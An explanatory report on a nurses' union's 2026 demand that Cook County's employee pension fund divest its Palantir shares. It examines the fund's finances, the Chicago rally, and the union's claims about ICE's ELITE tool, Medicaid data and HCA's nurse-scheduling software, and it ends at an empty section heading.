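# The Nurses' Demand That the Cook County Pension Fund Divest from Palantir

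## Palantir, the nurses' union and the county pension fund

In August 2026 a union of registered nurses called on the pension fund for employees of Cook County, Illinois, to sell its shares in the software company Palantir. Union members took the demand to the fund's offices in downtown Chicago on August 27. Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago nurses plan downtown protest against Palantir* reported that the holding was worth $28 million, citing the union. Cook County includes Chicago and many of its suburbs. It runs public hospitals where some of the union's nurses work, and those nurses contribute part of their pay to the fund.

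### Palantir

Palantir Technologies sells software that joins the records an organization keeps in separate systems, so that its staff can search and analyze them together. A hospital may keep nurses' schedules in one database, admissions in another and bed counts in a third. With these joined, a manager can see on one screen which wards will be short of staff that night. An army can do much the same with supply records, and an immigration agency with names and addresses. Because the software is so general, Palantir's customers have little in common, and most arguments about the company are about particular customers.

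Technology investor Peter Thiel co-founded Palantir, according to The Nerve, a British news outlet that has reported on pension money in the company. Alex Karp is the chief executive. Palantir's shares have traded on the stock market since 2020, so pension funds can buy them, and many have. For *These State Pension Funds Invest in Palantir* (2026), the news site Sludge asked eight state funds about their holdings.

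Governments are among Palantir's biggest customers. *NNU nurses to participate in nationwide protests against Palantir*, a press release from the nurses' union National Nurses United, reports $2.5 billion in federal money for the company from 2009 to 2025 and cites a $10 billion agreement that the Department of Defense announced in July 2025. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests, detains and deports immigrants, is also a customer. The union says the hospital groups HCA and MaineHealth are customers too.

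### National Nurses United

National Nurses United (NNU) is the largest US union of registered nurses, with more than 225,000 members by its own count. It works through affiliates, including state associations in New York, Michigan and Minnesota. The relevant affiliate in Chicago is the National Nurses Organizing Committee (NNOC), which grew out of the California Nurses Association and organizes nurses in many places outside California.

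NNOC represents registered nurses at Cook County Health, the county's public hospital system, which runs Stroger and Provident hospitals. County nurses took part in the union's campaign before the August rally. Brenda Langford, a registered nurse at Cook County Health, spoke at an earlier protest that pressed Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois to refuse Palantir's campaign contributions, and National Nurses United quoted her.

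The system accounts for half of the county's $10.0 billion budget for 2026, according to *Cook County Health* (Worthington, 2026), a study for the Civic Federation, a business-backed group that monitors public finances in Chicago. Its budget pays for about 7,700 full-time positions of all kinds, a third of the county's total. It serves 300,000 patients a year, according to *FY 2026 Cook County Budget*, a summary by Commissioner Degnen, a member of the county's elected board. Cook County Health (2026) says it is committed to serving all residents, whatever their ability to pay or immigration status, which helps explain why its nurses would take an interest in a supplier to ICE.

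Nurses who work for the county belong to its pension fund, whether or not they are in the union. Most of NNU's members, including those at private hospitals in Chicago, do not work for the county and so have no money in the fund.

### The Cook County Pension Fund

The Cook County Pension Fund's legal name is the County Employees' and Officers' Annuity and Benefit Fund of Cook County, and it dates from 1926. According to its *Investment Policy Statement* (2020), the fund provides retirement, death and disability benefits for county employees and for their surviving spouses, children and certain other dependents.

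A retirement board of nine trustees governs the pension fund. Under the 2020 policy, seven trustees are elected: three county employees, two retired county employees, and one employee and one retiree of the Forest Preserve District, which looks after the county's protected woods and open land. The other two are the county's comptroller and treasurer, or people they designate. The retirement board is separate from the Cook County Board of Commissioners, the elected legislature that sets the county's budget.

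The board has forest preserve seats because the same trustees also run the Forest Preserve District's pension fund. The Cook County Pension Fund's *Comprehensive Annual Financial Report* (2018) is addressed to a single retirement board that serves "ex officio" for the district's fund. At the end of 2019, the district's fund had $212 million and 546 working members, while the county fund had $11.5 billion and 19,551 working members.

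Both funds pay defined-benefit pensions, in which a formula, usually based on salary and years of service, sets what a retiree receives. Under a hypothetical formula of 2 percent of final average salary for each year worked, a nurse who retires after 30 years with a final average salary of $90,000 would receive $54,000 a year for life. In a defined-contribution plan, such as a 401(k), the same nurse's retirement income would depend on how the investments in an individual account had performed. The county's formula is less generous to anyone hired since the start of 2011, and it caps the salary that counts toward their pensions.

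The fund's money comes from deductions from employees' pay, contributions from the county, and investment returns. The Cook County Pension Fund (2020) presented its 2019 results to the county's commissioners. Employees paid in $135 million that year, about $6,900 for each working member, and the county paid $526 million. Investments earned $1.87 billion, nearly three quarters of the year's income. A good year for the stock market raised that share, but the fund does depend on investments, because the $661 million from employees and the county did not cover the $928 million it paid out in benefits and refunds.

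Investment income supplies most of an employee's pension over a typical career, according to the Civic Federation's *Cook County Pension Fund FY2023 Update* (2024). The fund assumes a return of 7 percent a year, and its actual returns averaged 7.4 percent from 2014 to 2023.

Calia (2026), in *Cook County FY2026 Budget*, counts 18,320 working members and 19,856 people drawing benefits in 2024, the latest year with audited figures. A decade earlier, working members comfortably outnumbered those drawing benefits. Calia gives the funded ratio as 65.93 percent, meaning the fund has about 66 cents in assets for each dollar of benefits it already owes. That figure uses a smoothed value of the assets, which spreads unexpected gains and losses over several years to limit the effect of any single year.

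The pension fund's assets were worth about $13 billion at market prices at the end of 2023, based on the Civic Federation's numbers. The gap between smoothed assets and obligations was $7.1 billion and the funded ratio was 65.9 percent, which together imply obligations of nearly $21 billion and smoothed assets of nearly $14 billion. At market prices, the assets covered 62.6 percent of obligations.

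A funded ratio of two thirds is weak in absolute terms but strong for Chicago, where the pension funds for police, firefighters and municipal employees are all around 25 percent funded. The county's ratio has risen from 55.4 percent in 2015, though not as steadily as Calia says. Calia's own yearly figures show that it peaked at 67.2 percent in 2021, slipped over the next two years and did not change in 2024.

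### The 2023 law

For most of the fund's history, state law set the county's annual contribution through a tax levy equal to 1.54 times what its employees had contributed two years before, regardless of what the fund owed. In a valuation for 2013, the fund's actuary, Buck Consultants, called this arrangement insufficient and projected that the fund would be insolvent in 2038. Applied to the employee contributions in the 2019 accounts, the multiplier gives about $208 million, well under half of what the county paid that year.

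The county had made up the difference voluntarily. In 2015 its commissioners narrowly approved a sales tax increase of one percentage point, largely for pensions, and from 2016 the county paid the fund extra under an agreement that the two sides renewed every year. The extra payments totaled $2.3 billion by the end of 2022, according to a 2023 Chicago Tribune report republished in The Windy City Word. But a later county board could stop the payments. Brent Lewandowski, then the fund's interim executive director, told commissioners in September 2022 that without the agreement the funded ratio would fall below 40 percent.

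Public Act 103-0529, which the governor signed in August 2023, made the practice mandatory. An actuary now calculates each year what the county must pay for the fund to reach 100 percent funding by 2047. The county may use any tax to pay it, whereas the old statute allowed only property tax. Under the method, called layered amortization, the county starts with a payment plan for the existing shortfall. If the next year's shortfall is larger or smaller than expected, for example because of a bad year in the markets or higher salaries, the actuary keeps the first plan unchanged and adds a second one for the difference.

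The contribution for 2026 is $581.2 million. General county revenue, mostly from the sales tax, covers 58 percent, property tax covers 35 percent, and a state tax on businesses covers the rest. Blake Yocom of the ratings agency S&P told the Tribune that the law was a milestone for the pension system, but that compulsory payments could leave the county with less financial flexibility in a downturn.

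### What county nurses have at stake

Under these rules a rise or fall in Palantir's share price would not change any nurse's pension, because the formula does not refer to investment returns. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2015 that public pensions are a contract whose benefits cannot be "diminished or impaired". If the fund loses money on a stock, the loss is added to the next layer of the county's payment plan, and taxpayers cover it over the following years. Gains reduce the county's payments.

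That protection depends on the fund having money to pay, and ten years before the law passed, the fund's own actuary expected it to run out. So county nurses have a financial interest in the health of the whole portfolio over decades, and any single stock matters to them only to the extent that it affects the portfolio's total value.

The nurses' claim to a say has to rest on other grounds, such as their contributions from every paycheck and the five of nine board seats that county employees and retirees fill. Unions in this kind of dispute also argue that the money belongs to the workers. CWA District 1, which made a similar demand in New Jersey, called the pension money there workers' "deferred wages", meaning pay they have already earned and will collect later. On that view, even the county's contributions belong to the employees as part of their pay. This reasonably describes where the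 money came from, but it fits less well with who carries the risk. In Cook County that is mainly taxpayers, who could make an equal claim to a say.

### Investment terms

How a fund holds a stock affects how easily it can divest. An *index fund* holds shares in every company on a published list, so nobody picks the stocks individually. A fund that tracks the S&P 500, a list of about 500 large US companies, has held Palantir since the company joined the list in September 2024, regardless of what the fund's investors think of it.

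A *separately managed account* is a portfolio that an outside manager runs for one client, who owns the shares directly and can set limits on which ones it holds. For example, a pension board might give a manager $200 million to invest in American companies and instruct it in writing not to buy tobacco stocks. The Cook County fund's 2020 policy has outside managers invest its money within guidelines that the board approves, and it leaves share voting to those managers.

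An investor who objects to what a company does has two main options. *Engagement* means keeping the shares and pressing the company to change through letters, meetings and shareholder votes. In February 2026, for example, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, wrote to a Palantir director asking for an independent review of the company's work for ICE and its parent department, as Audacy's *NYS pension funds scrutinize Palantir over ICE contract* reported. *Divestment* means selling an investment, and not buying it again, because of what the company does. New Jersey would be divesting if it sold the $138 million of Palantir stock that CWA District 1 found in one of its pension funds and did not buy it back. Some investors divest only if engagement fails. New York's state fund, which was already in touch with Palantir, told Sludge that divestment was "a last resort".

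Whichever course they prefer, trustees have a *fiduciary duty*, the legal duty to act with care and in the interest of the fund's members and pensioners. Cook County trustees therefore may not vote on matters likely to bring a direct, measurable gain to their own families or employers.

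## The Chicago rally of August 27, 2026

The rally outside the pension fund's offices was one of eight demonstrations that National Nurses United and its allies held that day, each in a different city. Few journalists covered the Chicago rally. Most of the information about it comes from a left-wing news site, the nurses' union and an allied union, with a little from local television.

### The call to join

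National Nurses United took sign-ups for the rally on a web page titled *Join union nurses’ Palantir Out Day of Action in Chicago*. The union scheduled the rally for noon on Thursday, August 27, and promised the location to anyone who registered. It asked registrants whether they were nurses and at which facility, or else which community organization they came from, so it evidently expected both nurses and members of community groups to attend.

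On that page the union called Palantir "the real-life evil corporation that makes all other evils possible". It accused the company of fueling mass deportation, illegal American wars and what it called Israel's genocide in Gaza, and of profiting from unsafe staffing in hospitals. It wanted hospitals, elected officials and the government to cut ties with Palantir. The union did not mention pensions there, so people who signed up because of that page may have learned about the pension demand only later. In its press release before the day of action, the union also left out pensions and addressed its demands to hospitals and elected officials.

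### The demand

On the morning of the rally, Fox 32 Chicago reported that the union wanted the retirement board to "fully divest" the fund's Palantir shares, which the union said were worth $28 million.

The nurses' union called on the retirement board, not the county's commissioners, to divest fully from Palantir, so a partial sale would not meet its demand. Fox 32 attributed the $28 million figure to the union and gave no other source for it.

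This wording is the station's summary, and it omits details a trustee would want before voting. It includes no deadline. It also leaves unclear whether the union wanted a ban on future purchases of Palantir shares, though divestment normally includes one, and what the board should do about any shares the fund holds through an index fund.

The union has since described the target more loosely. One of National Nurses United's *Illinois press releases* (2026), dated November 17, says nurses are pressing "Cook County leaders" to divest the pension fund. A reader could easily take that to mean the commissioners, although the release also mentions a meeting of the retirement board's investment committee.

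### Outside 70 West Madison Street

Fox 32 gave the location as the pension fund's building at 70 West Madison Street and the start time as noon. The main account of the rally is *Nurses protest nationwide against Palantir, citing ICE surveillance and hospital automation* (Harrison, 2026), by Cameron Harrison and Lenny Lamkin for the left-wing news site People's World. Harrison and Lamkin report that nurses and their allies rallied outside the building and blocked West Madison for about 15 minutes, chanting "No ICE, no war, no Palantir!" A photo caption describes union members marching.

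It isn't clear whether the speeches came before or after the blockade. Harrison mentions the blockade first, but that is weak evidence because news stories often start with the most dramatic event.

National Nurses United said in a statement after the protests, *Nurses hold nationwide civil disobedience actions to demand ‘Palantir Out!’*, that nurses had stopped traffic in all eight cities. This supports Harrison's account of the blockade, though Harrison is the only source for the 15 minutes. The union called the action civil disobedience, which usually means openly breaking a law in protest. Blocking a street without a permit would fit that definition, but the union did not say whether it had permits.

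The same statement describes a display that nurses set up in each city. They placed 50 pairs of baby shoes in the street, one pair for every ten babies the union says federal agents had detained since President Trump returned to office. They showed large images of notes written by some of the roughly 6,000 children the union says had also been detained. They carried big red umbrellas printed with eyes to show that nurses were watching Palantir. The shoes represented all the babies in the union's count, whether or not Palantir's software had played a part in their families' arrests.

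Harrison does not mention the shoes, notes or umbrellas, so the evidence for them in Chicago is the union's general statement about all eight cities, which is probably correct. Cardinal & Pine's *Asheville nurses protest AI software at NC's Mission Hospital* (2026) includes a local newspaper reporter's description of the protest in Asheville, North Carolina, where two men in safety vests laid out baby shoes among red umbrellas. Protesters there blocked a street for several minutes and chanted the Chicago slogan with the words in a different order, so the union had clearly given the cities a common plan.

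There is no known count of the Chicago crowd. The union said that "hundreds" of registered nurses took part nationwide, so the number in Chicago could have been anywhere from a few dozen to a couple of hundred, not counting any allies. A month later, close to 100 people protested outside a meeting of the state's investment board, according to *Illinois pension board hit with protest demanding divestment* (Lamkin, 2026).

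There are also no known reports of arrests in Chicago, of police clearing the street, or of anyone delivering the demand to a trustee or staff member inside the building. A short blockade could well have ended without arrests. But so few reporters wrote about the rally that the lack of reports is only weak evidence that the police stayed away or that the union never delivered its demand.

### The speakers

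The speaker with the most direct connection to the fund was a registered nurse whom Harrison identifies only as Elizabeth. She had 15 years' experience and worked at Cook County Hospital, now Stroger Hospital. As a county employee, she would belong to the pension fund. She said pension money "should be invested in our communities" and should not pay for war.

Elizabeth also held Palantir responsible for thousands of children "disappearing into ICE detention centers" and for thousands killed in what she called the genocide in Gaza. She said that hospital executives were rushing to replace nurses' clinical judgment with untested technology, including in decisions about how many nurses work on a unit during a shift. Harrison's quotation of this second complaint matches a sentence in the union's advance press release word for word, so it is better evidence of the union's position than of anything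 she had seen on her own ward. She may have been working from the union's talking points, which would be normal for a speaker at a union event.

Vicky Kurzydlo, recording secretary of the Chicago Teachers Union, argued that teachers and nurses should stand together because both look after people's well-being. She called Palantir "the absolute opposite" and objected to "data mining without people's permission to track down immigrants". She also said pension dollars could go to education and healthcare instead of ICE and war. Chicago's teachers have their own pension fund, so she was speaking as an ally rather than a member of the county fund.

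Husam Marajda, spokesperson for the Palestinian Community Network, spoke about a different pension fund. He told the crowd that the state's pension board had tripled its investment in Palantir since 2025, and he invited people to the September protest at the board's offices. According to Lamkin, Marajda's group had been demonstrating at the board's quarterly meetings for about two years.

Theo Clifford leads Local 1122 of UE, a national union whose members include graduate workers at Northwestern University, just north of Chicago. Clifford spoke about a deal that Northwestern had signed with the federal government the year before. In remarks quoted by UE (2026), Clifford accused the university of "eager complicity" and said the deal had "tightened the noose of surveillance" on members who are not US citizens, nearly a third of the people the local represents. Clifford argued that only workers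 standing together "within and across borders" could take power back from such institutions. None of the quoted remarks concern pensions, and their only connection to Palantir is the broader theme of surveillance.

A pastor from Arise, a faith-based labor organization, told People's World that his faith compelled him to love his neighbor and to fight "dehumanization in this country and in Palestine". Harrison does not make clear whether the pastor also addressed the crowd.

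There is no evidence that Jamie Brown, the president of National Nurses United, was in Chicago that day. Harrison quotes Brown immediately after describing the blockade, which could suggest that Brown was there, but the quote comes from the union's advance press release. Fox 32 had already published some of the same words that morning as part of a written statement.

### Reasons to divest and reasons to oppose Palantir

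Most of these arguments were about Palantir in general, and would equally justify opposing a hospital's contract with the company or a senator's decision to take its campaign money. Only Elizabeth and Kurzydlo are on record giving a reason that applies to nurses' or other workers' pensions in Cook County. Both gave much the same reason, that the money should support things that help local people.

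The trustees cannot spend the fund's assets on schools or clinics, because those assets exist to pay pensions. They can choose different investments, such as bonds that finance a local hospital, if these suit the fund. Elizabeth's phrase, "invested in our communities", is compatible with this. Kurzydlo's version, in Harrison's paraphrase, sounds closer to spending, though she may have meant the same thing. In either case, an investment manager told to sell Palantir would normally put the money into other companies, and the community would receive none of it unless the board also changed what the fund buys.

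The speakers, as reported, made a moral case for divestment: Palantir does serious harm, and nurses' retirement money should have no part in it. None of them called Palantir a bad investment or a danger to anyone's retirement, although trustees with a duty to protect members' pensions could most easily act on that kind of argument. Nor did anyone in the reported speeches use CWA District 1's argument from New Jersey that pension money is deferred wages. The nurses may well have made these points in Chicago or elsewhere, since rally speeches are short and reporters quote only parts of them.

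The union's national statement after the protests barely mentioned investments, though it quoted Kenny Morris of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization, as saying that Palantir has no place in "our hospitals, our utilities, our investments, or our government". In the same statement, Brown called for "public resources" to benefit working people instead of billionaires. Elizabeth said something similar about pension money, but Brown was discussing federal spending, particularly the cuts to Medicaid and Medicare in the 2025 budget law.

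### The quality of the reporting

Fox 32 published its article before the rally, so it cannot show what happened there. The article credits the union for its information and notes that the station had asked Palantir for comment and was waiting for a reply. It does not mention any attempt to contact the retirement board. Afterward the station posted a video, *Chicago nurses protest Palantir, demand pension fund divestment*, with a one-sentence caption confirming that nurses had protested and called on the county's pension fund to divest. The caption is useful because it comes from a mainstream outlet and treats the pension demand as the main point of the event.

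People's World, which openly takes the protesters' side, is the only outlet known to have published a written eyewitness account. Harrison's article says, in the writers' own voice, that Palantir supports an Israeli "ethnic cleansing effort in Gaza", and the site's contributor note describes Lamkin as "an Illinois activist". This is a reason for caution about how the article characterizes Palantir, but less of a reason to doubt that protesters blocked a street for about a quarter of an hour or that a particular official of the teachers' union spoke. Still, the article is the only source for the length of the blockade, the wording of the chant in Chicago, and the remarks by Elizabeth, Kurzydlo, Marajda and the pastor. Clifford's appearance has better support because UE reported it separately, although UE calls the nurses' union a close ally and was writing about its own local president.

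The Asheville reporter described the scene, interviewed a named nurse and obtained a response from the hospital she was criticizing, which gives some idea of the reporting that Chicago lacked. An editor's note disclosed that the newspaper's parent company was itself a Palantir customer.

As the story spread, accounts also tended to leave out the pension demand. UE told its members that the demonstrations were about hospital scheduling software and immigration enforcement. On September 16, Alvarez (2026), in *‘Purge Palantir!’*, introduced a podcast interview with three nurses, including Kiera Arbour of Chicago, by saying that the protesters wanted hospitals and elected officials to cut ties with the company. The introduction did not mention pension funds.

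The $28 million figure has the weakest support. Harrison says only that "millions of dollars in nurses' pension funds" are in Palantir, which is slightly misleading because the fund pools the money of all county employees and has no separate account for nurses. The union's national press releases about the day omit both the amount and the name of the fund. The figure in the news coverage therefore comes from the union through a single Fox 32 article, and it can be checked against the pension fund's own list of investments.

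## What the nurses object to, and the replies

The union accuses Palantir of helping ICE find people to deport, worsening hospital understaffing, and supporting Israel's war in Gaza. Its case is strongest on immigration, because internal ICE material and government court filings confirm much of what it says. The evidence about hospitals is thin, and nearly all of it comes from the union, its allies, Palantir, or Palantir's customers.

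### How ELITE works

National Nurses United says that Palantir developed and operates ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement), an application that helps federal agents identify people to arrest. Palantir confirms that ICE uses it. The *AI Use Case Inventory* of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, lists Palantir as the vendor and June 7, 2025 as the date ELITE went into operation.

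ELITE starts by collecting addresses. Some come from ICE's own databases and some from other agencies, including the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), according to *‘ELITE’*, the January 2026 article in which the technology news site 404 Media revealed how ICE was using the application. Addresses in arrest records and warrants are often mixed into untidy text, so ELITE uses commercially available large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to extract the addresses and put them into a standard format. DHS says the models do nothing else.

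An agent then sees a map of potential targets and can filter it by criteria such as location or operation. Selecting a person opens a dossier with a name, photograph, date of birth, address and Alien Number, the code the government gives each immigrant. The dossier also gives the source of the address and a "confidence score" for it, according to a user guide obtained by 404 Media. Officers review these leads, decide which to act on and share them with other ICE offices.

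The score concerns where a person lives, so even a high score is not evidence that ICE may lawfully arrest that person. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* makes the related criticism that relying on such scores raises questions about warrants and probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

DHS initially presumed ELITE was a "high-impact" use of AI, then decided it was not, because the AI only extracts addresses and officers check the results before acting. That reasoning fits the language models better than the application as a whole, because an address determines where agents go even if an officer has checked it first.

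### Individual addresses or whole neighborhoods

404 Media reported that ICE was using ELITE to find places where many people it might detain could be living. Its evidence included sworn testimony by an ICE official in Oregon, in the case of a woman whom agents had pulled from a van during a raid in Woodburn. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group that wants Palantir to end its ICE contract, also relies on sworn testimony from Oregon. EFF says agents use ELITE to decide where to carry out deportation sweeps, with information "pulled from all kinds of sources".

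Palantir (2026) rejected this description in a letter to EFF dated March 6. The company said that ELITE finds the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final deportation orders or serious criminal charges, and is not meant to pick out places where ICE could detain many people. Palantir said it combines data that ICE already has access to, including information that officers need to check whether a court order or a person's legal status rules out deportation. It added that its software keeps a permanent log of what users do, which can help investigate misuse.

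EFF responded that a leaked ELITE guide for "Special Operations" instructs operators to turn off filters to see every target in a dataset. The testimony came from an ICE official and the guide was written for ELITE's users, so they are better evidence on this point than Palantir's account of the tool's purpose. Both accounts could still be partly right, because a map of individual addresses also shows where they cluster. An agent can use it to visit one house or to choose a neighborhood. The log may help someone investigate afterward, but it does not prevent either use.

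Palantir used to be more cautious about this work. In 2020 it declined to contract with ICE's deportation branch because of the risk of "disproportionate immigration enforcement", as Mark Levine recalled in the New York City Comptroller's *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* (2026). Officers in that branch now use ELITE. In its letter to EFF, Palantir stresses continuity, saying it has worked with ICE since the Obama administration, notably on investigations of smuggling and drug trafficking, and that talks on the pilot contract that includes ELITE began under President Biden.

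Some of the union's broader claims go too far. Jamie Brown, its president, said that Palantir's technology had enabled "terror and violence" by both ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Palantir says it has no contract with CBP, and EFF accepts that the available evidence supports this.

The union also says that Palantir's tools centralize massive amounts of federal data. Palantir denies that it is building a "master database" and says that each customer's copy of its software is legally and technically separate. EFF says it never claimed that a single database existed. Palantir's denial does not address EFF's complaint that ICE can search several databases through one screen, which for an agent may amount to having a single database.

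### Medicaid records

The union says that ELITE relies partly on "improperly obtained Medicaid data". Medicaid is the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. States run it under the supervision of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency within HHS. Immigrants without legal status can appear in Medicaid records because the program pays for some of their emergency care.

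Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, wrote in an August 2025 ruling that CMS had long had a policy against sharing patients' data with ICE, and that since at least 2013 ICE had had a policy against using such data for immigration enforcement. CMS began sharing the data in June 2025. A group of states sued on July 1, according to the timeline in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Improper Sharing of Medicaid Data with ICE*.

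On August 12 Chhabria temporarily barred DHS from using Medicaid data from those states for immigration enforcement, including data it already had, as Courthouse News (2026) reported. In December the judge ruled that CMS could give ICE basic details about immigrants in those states who lacked legal status, such as their home addresses, dates of birth and immigration status, but not sensitive medical records or information about US citizens. The earlier order stayed in force until January 5, 2026.

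CMS broke the new limits almost immediately. On January 7 it sent ICE a dataset covering millions of people, including some in the country legally. Another dataset, of refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026), which drew on a July court filing by more than 20 Democratic attorneys general, reports that ICE then passed improperly shared data to Palantir. When the attorneys general asked how the government had made sure its contractors deleted the data, officials answered that someone had shared it in a Microsoft Teams chat and that it was no longer there.

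Chhabria suspended the sharing of data for immigration enforcement in late May, after federal officials admitted the January errors. More mistakes came to light in July. CMS had accidentally sent ICE the dataset of millions again while sharing records from states outside the lawsuit. Alberto Briseno, an ICE section chief, said staff had deleted that file and had not used it for law enforcement. A wider search the next day found that half a dozen users still had copies of the January version, and Briseno told the court that ICE could not be certain it had found every copy.

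Palantir told NPR that it had purged the dataset on the government's instructions. It said that customers control their own data, and that Palantir employees with access only help integrate and analyze it. The attorneys general gave the court a redacted transcript in which ICE staff appear to ask Palantir to delete the file. The transcript supports part of Palantir's account but does not show what the company did with the data beforehand.

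The union is therefore right that ICE improperly obtained Medicaid data and that Palantir received some of it. 404 Media's reporting also shows that ELITE uses addresses from HHS. But the union's case lacks evidence that the improperly shared records went into ELITE, and NPR did not report that they did. ICE may also hold some of its Medicaid data lawfully, because the December order allowed limited sharing. CMS and ICE, rather than Palantir, made the known errors.

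The law remains unsettled. The Justice Department asked Judge Chhabria to let ICE receive data on a broader group of immigrants. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that Chhabria has since told 22 states and the administration to agree on what the order should cover. He was unsure how it should apply to people with Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, which protects some immigrants who came to the country as children.

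### The detained children

The numbers behind the baby shoes at the August protests are sound, though the union's wording is imprecise. The figures match two counts by The Marshall Project, a nonprofit news organization that covers criminal justice. Both counts use ICE records that academics and lawyers obtained through the Deportation Data Project.

The Marshall Project's *ICE Has Detained 6,200+ Kids in Trump’s Second Term* (2026) counted everyone under 18 held in ICE detention from President Trump's return to office until mid-March 2026. On an average day ICE held 226 children, compared with 24 in President Biden's last year. The number peaked at more than 550 in January 2026 and fell below 90 by mid-March.

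The figure of 500 appears in The Marshall Project's *25 Babies and Toddlers Are in ICE Custody on an Average Day* (2026), produced with MS NOW. The figure covers children aged 3 and under, so many of the union's "500 babies" were toddlers. The Marshall Project (2025) had earlier counted only 20 infants among 3,800 detained children. The 500 are part of the 6,200, although the union's wording could suggest two separate groups.

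The total has grown since those counts. In October The Marshall Project reported that ICE had arrested more than 8,500 children during Trump's second term, though arrest and detention counts are not directly comparable.

ICE did not dispute the numbers in its replies. A spokesperson told The Marshall Project that "being in detention is a choice" and pointed to a program that pays people to leave the country. In another statement, ICE said detained families receive appropriate food, water and medical care. DHS went further when EdSource published figures for children from California, calling the data "cherry-picked" and saying ICE was "not targeting children".

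Palantir's part in these detentions is much harder to establish. According to Harrison, the union says the company's technology "enabled" them. There is no known count of how many of these families ICE used ELITE or any other Palantir product to find. ELITE went into operation more than four months after the start of the period covered by The Marshall Project's figures, so it cannot explain the earliest cases.

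ICE also detains many families without needing software to find them. The Marshall Project describes a two-year-old, Kaleth, whom ICE detained with his parents when they came to a scheduled appointment with immigration officials in California. Another boy, one-year-old Amir, arrived from Russia with parents who presented themselves at a legal border crossing.

ELITE probably contributed to some of the detentions, since ICE has used it to plan raids and some of the people ELITE finds have children. ICE also has other Palantir software, which may have contributed after arrests. But the evidence supports only the claim that Palantir supplies important tools to the agency that detained these children, which is narrower than the union's claim. In its letter to EFF, Palantir called attempts to connect its software to serious human rights abuses "speculative".

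### Nurse scheduling at HCA

National Nurses United's main example of Palantir's effect on nurses is Timpani, a scheduling system at HCA Healthcare, the country's largest for-profit hospital company. The union says that Timpani produces faulty schedules and moves staffing decisions from local managers to an office in Nashville, where HCA is based.

HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025) gives the company's account of Timpani. The software takes in nurses' skills, their preferred days and the hospital's scheduling rules. It then tries millions of combinations to find the best schedule for a unit, with a suitable mix of experienced and newer nurses. Nurses can see the schedule on a phone app, ask for time off and pick up extra shifts. Chesaney Leach, a nursing director at a Tennessee hospital, told staff who worried about machine errors that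 she would review the schedules herself.

HCA Healthcare says its own staff developed Timpani "in collaboration with Palantir" and that the scheduler follows a "rules-based" method. This means people write the rules the software applies, such as how many days in a row a nurse may work. Michael Schlosser, HCA's chief transformation officer, says in *AI at Scale* (2026), a podcast interview from the health policy research group KFF, that HCA also uses predictions of how busy each unit will be.

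The software draws up the schedule, but somebody at HCA has to choose the ratio of nurses to patients and hire enough nurses to meet it. Suppose the software predicts 24 patients on a ward. It will schedule six nurses if HCA's rule is one for every four patients, and four if the rule is one for every six. Schlosser described Timpani as taking "whoever the team is you have" on a unit and deploying those people well. By that description, the software cannot make up for a hospital employing too few nurses.

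In National Nurses United's *Union nurses to protest Palantir and HCA collaboration at Frist Gala* (2026), Valerie Jean, a nurse at an HCA hospital in Florida, said the solution to unsafe staffing was to "hire more nurses" and accused HCA of trying to use AI to justify further cuts. Software could help HCA justify cuts by making a thinly staffed schedule look like the result of a neutral calculation, but HCA would still be making the decision to cut.

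The claim about Nashville is unresolved. Leach's account suggests that managers in at least one hospital still check the schedules, though a central office could produce the schedules before managers see them. The union says HCA has refused to tell its nurses how far its work with Palantir extends or how it protects patients' and workers' data. The union's affiliate NNOC represents more than 10,000 nurses at 19 HCA hospitals, so their experience could help settle the claim.

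HCA started using Timpani at nine sites in 2023, and the American Medical Association's *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care* reports that it is in nearly 80 of the company's roughly 190 hospitals. HCA says the system has saved nursing leaders hundreds of hours and granted 98 percent of requests for days off. Hundreds of hours is not much for a company of that size, and neither figure measures whether wards have enough nurses or whether patients do better. Schlosser praised the software in the interview but also called its story "maybe a little bit of a cautionary tale".

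No known independent study has measured Timpani's effect on staffing or patients. Because HCA is rolling the system out gradually, researchers could compare hospitals that adopted it early with similar ones still waiting for it, tracking nursing hours per patient, falls and infections in both groups. Without such evidence, neither the union's claim that Timpani worsens short staffing nor HCA's claim that it improves care is established.

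Nurses' own accounts are useful but hard to check. In Gazetteer SF's *Nurses union takes to Market Street to demand ‘Palantir out!’* (2026), Jennifer Lloyd, a nurse from San Luis Obispo, California, says that hospitals using Palantir often put patients in infection rooms unnecessarily, leaving no beds for patients with infections. The article does not say where Lloyd saw this happen, and many of the nurses who spoke to its reporter did not know whether their own hospital used the software.

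### A fifth of hospital beds

In its statement after the August protests, the union said that Palantir "manages more than one-fifth of U.S. hospital beds". It had been more careful in April, when it said that an unnamed Palantir executive claimed the company's software was managing 21 percent of beds by August 2024.

Popular Democracy and American Friends Service Committee's *Palantir in Healthcare* (2026), a campaign fact sheet, also attributes the 21 percent figure to "company executives". Its footnote gives the title of one Forbes article, about a Palantir lawsuit, but the web address of another, so the original remark is hard to find.

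A lower figure from the previous year comes from a named source, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, who said "we're at 13% of beds in the U.S.", according to a 2023 CNBC report republished by Newsio. In February 2025, a Palantir spokesperson told MedCity News (2025) that the company worked with more than 30 percent of US healthcare providers "by beds". All these numbers come from Palantir, which has an interest in making its business sound large, and nobody outside the company is known to have checked them.

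"Works with" is probably a better description than "manages". A count of providers "by beds" seems to include all the beds at Palantir's customers, whatever they use the software for. A 500-bed hospital that used Palantir only to deal with insurance companies would then add 500 beds to the total. Palantir's *AI for Hospitals* (2025), a slide presentation, lists billing and clinical research among its software's uses, alongside staffing and bed capacity.

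Some hospitals use Palantir's software to help manage their beds. At Tampa General Hospital, it recommends where to place patients, according to the campaign fact sheet. Cleveland Clinic says its Palantir system lets staff view and forecast bed availability and patient demand. The 21 percent figure may cover only hospitals like these, but Palantir's public statements do not make that clear. Even at these hospitals, employees remain responsible for the beds and the patients.

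### MaineHealth and patient data

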